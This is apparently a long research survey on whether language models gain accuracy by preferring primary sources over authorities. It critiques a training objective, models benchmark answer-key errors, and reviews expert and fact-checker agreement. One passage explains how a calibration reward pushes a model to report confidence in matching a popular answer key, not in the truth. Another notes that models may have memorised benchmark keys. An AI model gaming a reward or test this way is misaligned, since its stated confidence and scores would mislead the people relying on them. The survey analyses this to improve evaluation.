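| Kumar and Chopra | No | Yes, when the source is wrong | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | Yes, when the source is wrong | No |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman | Partly | Yes | No, since the reputable source is always right |
| Bashlovkina and colleagues | No | Only as agreement, whatever the reason | No |
| Pradhan and Goley | Partly | Yes, for apparent expertise | Partly, by comparing valid and impossible statistics |
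| Khurana and colleagues | No | Yes, for citations | Partly, by comparing true and false claims |
| Mammen and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly, by comparing right and wrong endorsements |

Only the last column bears directly on accuracy. The DeepSeek model above got 54.3% of the medical questions right on its own, 92.4% when a physician endorsed the right answer, and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. Following physicians would therefore raise its overall accuracy as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time. Training the model to ignore physicians would improve its score on any test made up of wrong endorsements, but would probably make it less accurate in a hospital.

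Kumar and Chopra recommend measuring both the rejection of false claims and the use of correct evidence. A model that followed an authority only when the authority was right would keep most of the gain from the physician's right answers and lose little from the wrong ones. To do that, it would need evidence about the answer beyond a one-line endorsement. The original records behind an expert's opinion could provide that evidence, but none of these studies tests whether a model uses such records to correct an expert who has misread them.

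## Does preferring primary sources make a model more accurate?

A preference for primary sources can change a model's accuracy only on conflict questions, where primary and secondary sources lead to different answers. Whether it makes the model more accurate depends on how often each kind of source is right on those questions, and there are good arguments on both sides.

### The case for each kind of source

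Summaries lose detail, and later summaries copy the resulting mistakes. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter about 11,882 hospital patients who had received opioids. The letter reported only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) traced 608 later citations of the letter. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. A doctor who read the original would have quickly seen that it didn't cover people who took opioids at home for months.

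Institutions can also be wrong together. If ten health agencies rely on the same review, their ten endorsements amount to one piece of evidence. In the 1990s, American medical bodies encouraged many women to consider hormone therapy after menopause, partly to prevent heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, found slightly more heart disease among those taking a common combination of hormones. A language model trained on thousands of pages of the old advice might have kept repeating it.

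But the old advice also came from primary sources. Dozens of original studies had compared women who chose to take hormones with women who didn't, and the hormone users had less heart disease, probably because they were healthier and wealthier to begin with. A reader in 1995 who trusted only original research would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the medical bodies. A better study corrected it, and seeing why that study was better took expertise.

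The main argument for authoritative sources is that they weigh many records at once. If chance typically puts one study's estimate off by s, it puts the average of n similar, independent studies off by s/√n. Averaging sixteen studies therefore cuts the random error to a quarter, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Specialists also know things a single record doesn't show, such as a faulty instrument or failed attempts to repeat the result.

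A single primary source can be very misleading. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report on 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of children found no link, and the journal retracted the report in 2010. A health agency's page on the vaccine takes account of the later studies and the retraction, so a model that preferred the original report to that page would be wrong about whether the vaccine is linked to autism.

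### The Empirical Distrust objective

Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, has proposed a training objective called Empirical Distrust that explicitly favours primary sources. He released it as public-domain code on 25 November 2025. An open-source project adapts his code for Apple computers, and its *Complete Training Guide* explains how to train a model with the objective.

Every training document carries two numbers. The authority weight, w, runs from 0 to 0.99 and is higher for sources that are more "official" or coordinated. The provenance entropy, H, is meant to measure how varied the evidence behind the document is, in bits. The objective adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

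Added loss = 2.7 × (ln(1 − w) + H)²

The guide compares a primary source from before 1970 with a statement of modern consensus. The primary source has w = 0.05 and H = 7.5, so the bracket is ln(0.95) + 7.5 ≈ 7.45 and the added loss is 2.7 × 7.45² ≈ 150. The consensus statement has w = 0.90 and H = 1.0, so the bracket is ln(0.10) + 1.0 ≈ −1.30 and the added loss is about 4.6. The guide concludes that primary sources contribute about 32 times as much to the training signal as consensus statements.

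That conclusion is wrong because the added term contributes nothing to the training signal for either source. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, but the authority weight and the entropy are fixed labels on the document that don't depend on those parameters. The gradient of the added term (its rate of change as the parameters change) is therefore zero.

Suppose a small change to the model lowers the cross-entropy on a document from 2.00 to 1.99. The total loss then falls from 152.00 to 151.99 if the document is the old primary source, and from 6.60 to 6.59 if it is the modern one. The loss falls by 0.01 in both cases, the same as it would without the added term.

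The printed code confirms this. Roemmele's function takes the authority weight, the entropy and the constant 2.7 (which users can change), none of which the model produces. The version for Apple computers does the same calculation for a batch of documents. The guide's data-preparation script writes the authority weight and entropy into the training file before training starts, and the training step adds the function's result to the cross-entropy. Changing the constant, or the separate weight that the guide puts on the whole term, changes the size of the added number but has no effect on training.

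The guide attributes sudden jumps in the training loss partly to the size of the added term. A term with no gradient can make the displayed loss jump when a batch contains more old documents, but it can't destabilise training.

To give primary sources 32 times the influence, a developer would have to multiply each document's cross-entropy by a weight instead of adding a number to it. This weighting would have roughly the same effect as showing the model each old document 32 times. The model would get better at predicting the wording of old patents, but it would not necessarily learn to believe a patent over an encyclopedia when they disagree.

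Roemmele's formula would also produce strange weights. The table applies it to the labels that the guide gives for some of its datasets.

| Documents | Authority weight | Provenance entropy | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical philosophy | 0.08 | 7.5 | 149 |
| US patents from before 1970 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 130 |
| Historical newspapers | 0.15 | 6.0 | 92 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.50 | 3.5 | 21 |
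| Scientific papers | 0.60 | 3.0 | 12 |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Because of the square, the number falls to nearly zero for news summaries and then rises again as authority increases. If these numbers served as weights, Wikipedia would count about 130 times as much as a news summary, even though Wikipedia is more suspect according to the guide.

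Letting the model influence the labels, for example by calculating them from the sources it cites, would not help either. Training lowers the loss, which is highest for the sources that models should trust according to the guide, so the model would learn to cite news summaries instead of patents.

### What the labels measure

The guide's scoring program raises a document's authority weight for citations, phrases such as "experts agree" and signs of an institution, including "WHO", "Nature" and web addresses ending in .gov or .edu. It lowers the weight for documents from before 1970 and for words such as "patent", "measurement" and "experiment". Much of this scoring measures age and institutional standing. A new dataset on a government website is a primary source, but its address would count against it. Classical philosophy gets a low authority weight, although a philosophical treatise is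 usually a first-hand record only of its author's opinions.

The entropy labels are even harder to justify. Shannon entropy, the measure named in Roemmele's code, is highest when many sources contribute equally. A value of 7.5 bits corresponds to about 181 sources contributing equally (2^7.5 ≈ 181). The guide assigns 7.5 bits to a 1923 patent, which is one applicant's description of one invention.

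Following the guide will still change a model, because ordinary training on the documents has an effect. The guide recommends that 25–30% of the documents have low authority, 25–35% medium and 35–40% high. If there are too few low-authority documents, the program keeps all of them and discards some of the others. A model trained on this mixture might well pick up the vocabulary and attitudes of old books. To test whether the formula adds anything, a developer could train twice on the same documents in the same order, once with the weight on the added term set to zero. The two models should be identical apart from rounding errors.

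### How the guide judges success

The guide recommends three main measurements after training:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions about sources, and should choose the primary source more than 66% of the time.
2. Its perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises it, should be lower on low-authority documents than on high-authority ones.
3. Its confidence in primary sources should be more than 1.15 times its confidence in modern ones.

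One question asks for the most reliable source on physics experiments of the 1920s. The options are a Wikipedia article, a German laboratory notebook from 1923 with the original measurements, a modern textbook and a government website. The notebook is the correct choice, and many models would probably pick it without special training. The guide sets fixed targets and doesn't require the untrained model's scores, so a model may pass even if the training had no effect.

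None of the three measurements tests whether the model's answers are true. A model could choose the notebook, misread it and still pass. One would expect ordinary training on old documents to lower perplexity on such documents, and confidence in a source can rise whether or not the source is right. A shorter set of checks includes questions such as whether expert agreement is sufficient evidence, and rewards sceptical replies. Another group of questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, checks only that the model doesn't refuse to answer.

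The guide also prints scores, including 17 out of 20 on the source questions, under the heading "Expected Output" as examples of what a user should hope to see. They can't all come from real runs. The sample log shows a 70-billion-parameter model finishing 10,000 training steps in about four hours, while the guide's hardware table lists 24 to 48 hours for the same model. According to the guide, the added loss should also fall from about 1.5 to 0.5 during training. With fixed labels, it can fall only by chance, depending on which documents come up. And if 28% of the documents each add at least 92, as the labels imply, the average added loss is at least about 26.

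Empirical Distrust provides no evidence on whether preferring primary sources makes a model more accurate, because its added term can't affect the model and its tests would not detect a change in accuracy.

### When switching pays

Suppose a different objective did work, and a model that had always followed authoritative sources began to follow primary ones. Let c be the share of all questions that are conflict questions. Among these, let a be the share on which the authorities are right and p the share on which the primary sources are right. The change in accuracy is then

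c × (p − a)

Suppose primary sources and authorities conflict on 8% of questions, and one of the two is always right. If authorities are right on 70% of these questions and primary sources on the other 30%, always switching from the authorities' answer to the primary source's changes accuracy by 0.08 × (0.30 − 0.70), a loss of 3.2 percentage points. If authorities are right on only 40%, switching gains 1.6 points. Switching is less attractive if both sources are sometimes wrong. For example, if authorities are right on 70% of the conflicts, primary sources on 20% and neither on the remaining 10%, the loss grows to 4.0 points.

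A model doesn't have to follow the same kind of source every time. If it switches on a share h of the conflict questions that the authorities get wrong, and on a share f of those they get right, the change is

c × [(1 − a) × h − a × f]

The table compares four policies for a model with 8% conflict questions, again assuming that one of the two sources is always right.

| What the model does on conflict questions | Change if authorities are right on 70% | Change if authorities are right on 40% |
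|---|---|---|
| Always follows authorities | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows primary sources | −3.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Switches on 60% of the authorities' errors and 20% of their correct answers | +0.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Switches only when authorities are wrong | +2.4 points | +4.8 points |

Even the imperfect judge in the third row does better than either fixed rule in both columns, though only slightly in the 70% column. If it switched on 30% of the authorities' correct answers instead of 20%, it would lose 0.2 points there. Switching selectively raises accuracy only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 2.3 when authorities are right on 70% of conflict questions and 19 when they are right on 95%.

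All these gains are small because most questions involve no conflict. A general benchmark could easily miss them, even though always switching in the 70% case would lower accuracy on the conflict questions by 40 points.

### How often established medical practice is wrong

Nobody has measured a for the questions people ask language models. Medicine offers some evidence, because researchers sometimes run a careful trial of a treatment that doctors already use.

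Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) showed the practice to be no better, or worse, than a simpler or older alternative, and 138 (38%) supported it. Excluding the rest, which were inconclusive, established practice was right 49% of the time. At that rate, if the new trial is right exactly when the practice is wrong, always siding with the trial would gain only about 0.2 points in the 8% example.

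That last assumption is odd, because the researchers counted a practice as wrong when the new trial went against it, which treats the trial as always right. The 49% is better read as an estimate of how often established practice survives a serious test.

It is also very likely too low as an estimate for medicine as a whole. Researchers seldom spend millions testing a treatment that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg, and leading journals have reason to prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked at more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, about 13%. Their total includes trials of new treatments, which could not reverse an established practice, so the 13% isn't comparable with the 40%.

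The reversals show that authorities are wrong often enough to matter. But they offer little support for preferring old records, because new, large and well-designed trials overturned the practices. A formula that favours documents from before 1970 would have favoured many of the studies that the mistaken practices were based on.

### How often single studies hold up

The nearest evidence for p comes from projects that repeat published experiments. Their results vary a good deal by field and by how the organisers chose the studies.

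| Project | How the studies were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015), psychology | 100 studies from 2008 issues of three journals, with replication teams choosing from a list | 36% of replications statistically significant, against 97% of the originals |
| Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), social science | 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* from 2010 to 2015 | 62% significant in the same direction |
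| Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), cancer biology | Influential papers from 2010 to 2012, with 50 of 193 planned experiments completed | The typical positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original |

A failed replication doesn't prove the first study wrong, because the second team may have made an error or worked under different conditions. The samples also over-represent striking findings from prominent journals, which are more likely than routine measurements to be flukes. The cancer project's organisers could complete only the experiments for which they could get enough information and materials. None of these rates applies to other primary sources, such as birth certificates or rainfall tables.

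Whether a primary source's findings hold up depends heavily on the type of study. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis compared 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment with later research. The later research contradicted the original finding or found a weaker effect for five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, but for only nine of the 39 randomised trials. A model that treated all 45 simply as primary sources would miss this difference in reliability.

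Replication rates don't measure how often studies are right when they disagree with the authorities, because they also count studies that agree. Suppose a health agency answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, single studies answer 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions in 100, and the agency will be right on 36 of those, or 86%. If a large trial that is right 97% of the time replaces the single study, the trial and the agency will disagree on about 12 questions in 100, and the trial will be right on 78% of those.

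In practice the errors are related because agencies read the studies, so exact figures are unreliable. The calculation still shows why a general preference for one kind of source is a poor rule. The better choice depends on which record is available and how good it is compared with the authority it contradicts.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A label can affect what a model learns if the label is part of the text the model reads. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

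The experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. The model trained on questions and answers such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and on separate definitions linking each string to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. The first tag appeared only on definitions that fitted the answers and the second only on definitions that didn't, but the model was not told what the tags meant.

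In the next stage, the model trained only on new definitions for other people, all of them correct. A third carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag the model had never seen. The researchers then asked the model about these people. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, so it had learned more from the source with the better record. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was greater in larger models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

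In this way, ordinary training can teach a model to trust some sources over others, but several of the results limit what a developer could do with it. When the tag was right about 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions showed which were true. A truthful model would need to avoid deferring to a source's reputation like this on conflict questions.

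On direct questions about a string's name, the model did better with definitions that carried the unfamiliar tag than with those that carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not recur when they combined the two stages. The effect also depended on word order and disappeared if the name came before the random string.

A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could not identify which tag had introduced a given person. The model had probably learned some definitions more strongly than others without storing where each came from. If so, it could not discount what it had already learned from a source that later proved unreliable.

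The reliable source in this experiment was the one that agreed with the rest of the training text. The researchers warn that a model could learn to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable in the same way, simply because they are widespread and consistent. An original record that contradicts thousands of web pages would look like text with the unreliable tag. This kind of learning should therefore favour authoritative sources where they agree with most of the web, and it provides no obvious way to detect when most of the web is wrong.

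Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later used real information about sources in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placing web addresses before documents during most of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched an ordinary one while using a third less data. Starting a prompt with the invented address factquizmaster.com also improved its answers to general-knowledge questions. The model had learned what sort of text to expect from an address, which is useful but isn't the same as weighing one source against another. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe models trained with such labels as small proofs of concept that lack modern later-stage training. They expect larger ones to judge sources better, and note that training usually doesn't present several documents on the same subject together.

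### Knowing when to switch

To switch at the right time, a model must accurately estimate how reliable a source is on the question at hand and then use that estimate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, separates these two abilities. The benchmark attributes altered answers to real news outlets that outside raters have scored for reliability, so researchers can distinguish a model that rates an outlet wrongly from one that rates it correctly but doesn't use that rating.

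Even a stated reliability may not help. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two open models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice exam questions after reading that a predictor had chosen a certain option. The prompt also gave the predictor's success rate. By Bayes' rule, with four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a predictor that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of its chosen option against any other by

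3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, which is chance, the multiplier is 1 and the advice should have no effect. At r = 0%, the multiplier is 0 and the model should rule out the recommended option. Both models moved substantially towards the recommended option in both cases, and they moved further when the predictor was right 1% of the time than when it was right 5% of the time. These models could not have switched sensibly between sources, even if they had known exactly how reliable each one was.

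Reliability also varies by subject. Learn2Discern's ratings apply to whole outlets, which *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* calls a core limitation because credibility depends on the claim. That paper's experiment gives fictional informants controlled accuracy records, then attributes the same claim to each, to test how much a good record on one subject increases trust on another. For some claims, such as spiritual explanations of an event, the task has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether that trust is justified.

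Any fixed label for primary sources has the same problem, because a single authority weight for each document can't show that the document is better evidence for some claims than for others. A patent from 1923 is excellent evidence of what its inventor claimed but poor evidence that the machine worked. A physicist's notebook is the best record of what the instrument showed that day, but a modern reference book will usually give a better value for the quantity measured.

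### Models trained only on old texts

The Empirical Distrust guide treats documents from before 1970 as more trustworthy, so a model trained entirely on old documents is an extreme version of the mixture it recommends. Several groups have built such models, mainly to study how language models generalise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

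For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing power on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but considerably worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so the model trained on old texts did worse even on subjects those texts could have covered.

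This is weak evidence against primary sources, because old text differs from modern text in other ways. The pages had to be scanned, and text-recognition software makes many mistakes with old print. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Old publications may also cover different subjects from those in modern knowledge tests. And the collection was not limited to primary sources, since encyclopedias, textbooks and expert consensus already existed in 1930.

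Historians have also criticised the collection for what it leaves out. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack point out that much of the past was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most digitised handwritten documents have not been transcribed. The remaining texts were probably written mostly by wealthy white men. When asked about women, talkie has generated the claim that a woman is intellectually inferior to a man, a common view in its sources. Polay and colleagues add that the developers have not released a list of the training documents, so outsiders can't check what is missing.

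Their criticism applies to any objective that rewards a model for relying on archives. Powerful people and institutions decided which records to keep, so an archive can have the same biases as the authorities it is supposed to correct. Historians deal with this by comparing documents and asking who wrote them and why, which is closer to what a good authoritative source does than to preferring one kind of document.

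Old-text models could still help to measure how often each kind of source is right, because later research has settled many disputes that were open in 1930. Most geologists then rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, although he had pointed to matching fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. A researcher could give such a model Wegener's evidence and a textbook's rejection of the theory, and see which its answer followed. A fair test would also need cases where the authorities were right, such as their dismissal of N-rays, a supposed form of radiation. The French physicist René Blondlot reported N-rays in 1903 and supported his claim with photographs, but other physicists could not reproduce the effect. The developers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training text. Talkie's filters were meant to do this, but the model still learned about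 the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

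## What if the reference answer is wrong or disputed?

Every measure of accuracy or calibration relies on the answer key being correct, but a model's answer can differ from the key without being wrong.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. A question in Humanity's Last Exam described a patient with a paralysed eye nerve, and the reference answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain. In other cases, there is one correct answer, but experts or good sources disagree about what it is. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Other questions have more than one correct answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so either year correctly answers a question about when it appeared there.

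A wrong reference answer needs correcting, a disputed fact needs a statement of the uncertainty, and a question with several answers needs rewriting or a key that accepts more answers. These cases are easy to confuse. *PremiseCheck* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 178 comments that experts had judged incorrect, all from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.5 labelled only 65 as factual errors, 92 as matters of judgement and 21 as unclear. By this count, treating all 178 as false statements would have overstated the number of factual errors almost threefold.

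### How often answer keys are wrong

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. They had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. They read all 56 and found that the grader had made 15 mistakes and the third person 13. The other 28 questions had real faults.

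The true rate may well be higher, because people who consult the same web page will make the same mistake. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The team required sources from at least two websites, but this helps only if neither site copied the other.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared SimpleQA's answer key with the original web pages and with answers from models that could search. They dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions that reached this stage (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. This 12% is not an estimate for all of SimpleQA, because earlier steps had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which are more likely to have a faulty key. They corrected other answers but did not report how many. They also replaced exact numbers with ranges, so any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts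 as correct for Lilongwe, Malawi. Together, these changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%.

MMLU is an older multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of the whole test is faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer key. When only the 43 sound virology questions were counted, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to first among ten models, but first and fifth place were one question apart. Gema and colleagues report the rise as 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from a ranking of dozens of models.

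Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems. The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), estimates an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, rising to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate is 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. One of its examples was a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists don't expect it to be a gas.

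Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, certifying 668 as they stood, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 undecided. The figure of 668 understates how many answer keys were right, because many repairs corrected only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and reviewers certified a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. Their test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and by 10 points on the exam overall, excluding questions with images, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the exam.

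Some of the repairs are open to dispute. In one technique, a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. A question asked how often the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than always", because rounding differences on real chips can change the result. The new answer is "always", which is correct in theory. Models also helped check and repair the questions, so the new answer key may favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

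Selecting hard questions raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 3% have a wrong reference answer. A model matches 90% of the correct reference answers but only 5% of the wrong ones. If the developer keeps only the questions that the model fails, about 97 questions with correct reference answers and 28 with wrong ones remain, so the share with wrong answers rises from 3% to 23%. Humanity's Last Exam used a filter like this, and expert reviewers saw only the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed.

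### How a faulty key can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 60 of the keys are wrong. Two models take the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 questions with a correct key | 780 | 790 |
| Repeats the wrong key on the other 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Truly right on the other 60 | 5 | 45 |
| Benchmark score | 830 | 795 |
| Questions truly right | 785 | 835 |

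Model A leads by 35 questions on the benchmark, although model B gives 50 more correct answers. The benchmark credits 50 false answers from model A and gives no credit for 45 true answers from model B.

Random errors in the answer key do less harm than errors that a model shares, which raise that model's score and lower the score of a model that answers correctly. If the 60 errors were typos that no model would reproduce, model A would score 780 and model B 790. Model B would still be ahead, but by less than it should be.

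The difference between a model's benchmark accuracy and its true accuracy is

e × (m − t)

where e is the share of keys that are wrong, m is the share of those on which the model repeats the key, and t is the share on which it is truly right. This comes to +4.5 points for model A and −4.0 points for model B. Since m − t can be anything from −1 to 1, an error rate of 6% could distort the gap between two models by up to 12 points, and a rate of 3% by up to 6. Calibration training has mostly changed accuracy by only a point or two. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance but not this distortion.

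A model and an answer key are likely to share errors when the model and the people who write the key rely on the same web pages. The model may also have memorised the key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest memorisation as a possible reason.

The filter in Humanity's Last Exam probably had the opposite effect, because it removed questions on which the models of the time gave the same wrong answer as the key. Most of the wrong keys that remained would then have marked models' true answers as incorrect. Consistent with this, correcting the exam raised every model's accuracy by 7 to 12 points. The seven models in the results table stayed in the same order overall. Their order shifted only on the changed questions, where GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.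 Many wrong keys can therefore leave a ranking unchanged, but far fewer can reverse it if models repeat them.

This matters most for training objectives that change which sources a model relies on. If the answer key comes from authoritative publications, a model that learns to recognise their mistakes will look like model B.

### What a model learns from a faulty key

RLCR's calibration reward counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference answer. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating the probability that its answer matches the reference, which may differ from the probability that its answer is true.

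Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence in the model's training text gives the popular one a 20% chance of being true and the other an 80% chance. People who write answer keys tend to use popular sources, so the popular answer has an 85% chance of being in the key and the other has a 15% chance. If the model states the confidence that maximizes its reward, its average reward is the square of the chance of matching the key, which is 0.85² = 0.72 for the popular answer and 0.15² = 0.02 for the other. Training will therefore push the model to give the popular answer with 85% confidence, when 20% would be correct. A test whose key comes from the same sources would show perfect calibration.

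If 6% of the reference answers are wrong at random, a model that is certain of the truth gets the highest average reward by stating 94% confidence. That makes it slightly underconfident but doesn't change which answer it gives.

Faulty questions also distort measurements of calibration. After Zhai and colleagues repaired the exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points on the questions they changed, and from 45 to 36 on the whole exam. Clearer wording may explain some of the fall, but part of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the exam.

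### How often experts agree

Many reference answers for contested claims come from fact-checkers, whose reliability is disputed. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat political claims as true or false when many are neither. A politician may combine several claims in one sentence, assert a cause that nobody can isolate, or predict the future. Uscinski and Butler also criticised how fact-checkers choose which statements to check and how they turn evidence into verdicts.

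Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that the two had generalised too much, partly from outlets that don't check facts regularly. She presented evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski answered that consistency is not accuracy, and he has a point, since fact-checkers who share sources or assumptions can all make the same mistake. But Amazeen's evidence counts against the idea that verdicts are arbitrary.

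Later studies show that agreement depends on the claims and on how finely fact-checkers grade them. Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten appeared in both. On those, the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, with more agreement on plain falsehoods than on half-truths. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

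κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two judges who each accept 80% of claims would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) found much more agreement in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Snopes and PolitiFact had both rated 749 matching claims, and after the researchers allowed for small differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. An answer key can therefore be quite consistent if it only separates true claims from false ones, but is much less consistent if it distinguishes "half true" from "mostly false".

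*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem: to know whether a method of identifying misinformation is reliable, one must already know which claims are misinformation. Relying on expert consensus only partly solves this, because experts may endorse a joint statement for practical reasons despite private doubts, and they are most likely to agree on the easiest questions. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by waiting for events to settle a claim.

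Specialists can agree even less than fact-checkers. In *Selective Reception*, Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026) studied later writers who explained the work of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi whose Bible commentary hints at mystical teachings. The researchers used language models to turn each passage into a list of relations between ideas, such as a writer identifying mercy with a particular divine power. Two scholars of this tradition independently judged whether each of 147 relations was correct, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.18).

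Kappa can be low even when judges usually agree, if nearly all the items belong in one category. In the same study, two language models agreed on about 90% of the 473 relations they judged, yet their kappa was 0.36. But Miller and colleagues report that the scholars often disagreed, and attribute this to the material. Whether a writer "identifies" two ideas or merely "associates" them is a matter of interpretation. The scholars rejected 44% of the relations labelled "symbolizes", but only 12% of those with the vaguer label "associated with".

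The researchers conclude that neither scholar's verdicts can be accepted without question as the correct answers. They use a language model's scores only to compare systems, and warn that its errors may affect some systems more than others. This caution is justified, because on 60 relations where the scholars agreed with each other, the model that produced all the published scores agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.04).

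### Correcting the key from the evidence

The obvious way to fix a mistaken answer key is to check suspicious answers against the original evidence. Gema and colleagues traced questions back to their sources where they could, and concluded that many of the virology errors probably arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook. In Zhai and colleagues' project, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs, and a third group chose one, combined them or left the question undecided.

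Deciding which questions to check is difficult. Checking only those where a good model disagrees with the key takes the least work, but it misses every wrong key that the model agrees with. In the example above, an auditor who checked the 170 questions that model A failed would find only 10 of the 60 wrong keys. Checking the 205 that model B failed would find 55.

Checking labels only where models disagree with them can overstate the models' accuracy. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 disagreements between two models and human labels, and found that people had made many of the mistakes. Counting those in the models' favour would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The paper does not claim that figure, because the labels might also be wrong where the models agreed with them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents,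 has a similar limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on, so the overall error rate in the reference answers remains unknown.

A random sample avoids this bias, but it has to be fairly large. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong, checking 300 questions would typically give an estimate between about 3% and 9%.

On conflict questions, auditors who always side with the primary source will produce an answer key that favours any model trained to do the same. They need to weigh all the evidence, including whether later work has overturned the original record. Some questions will remain open even then. The MMLongBench-Doc-V2 team left about 95 answers unchanged, although a capable system disagreed with them, because nobody could prove them wrong.

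### Keeping the spread of expert answers

When experts can't settle a question, an evaluator can keep all their verdicts instead of choosing one. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of model-written answers, then scored automatic judges against all 600 verdicts from five of these people. A judge therefore got partial credit for a view that only some of the five held. In most disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner.

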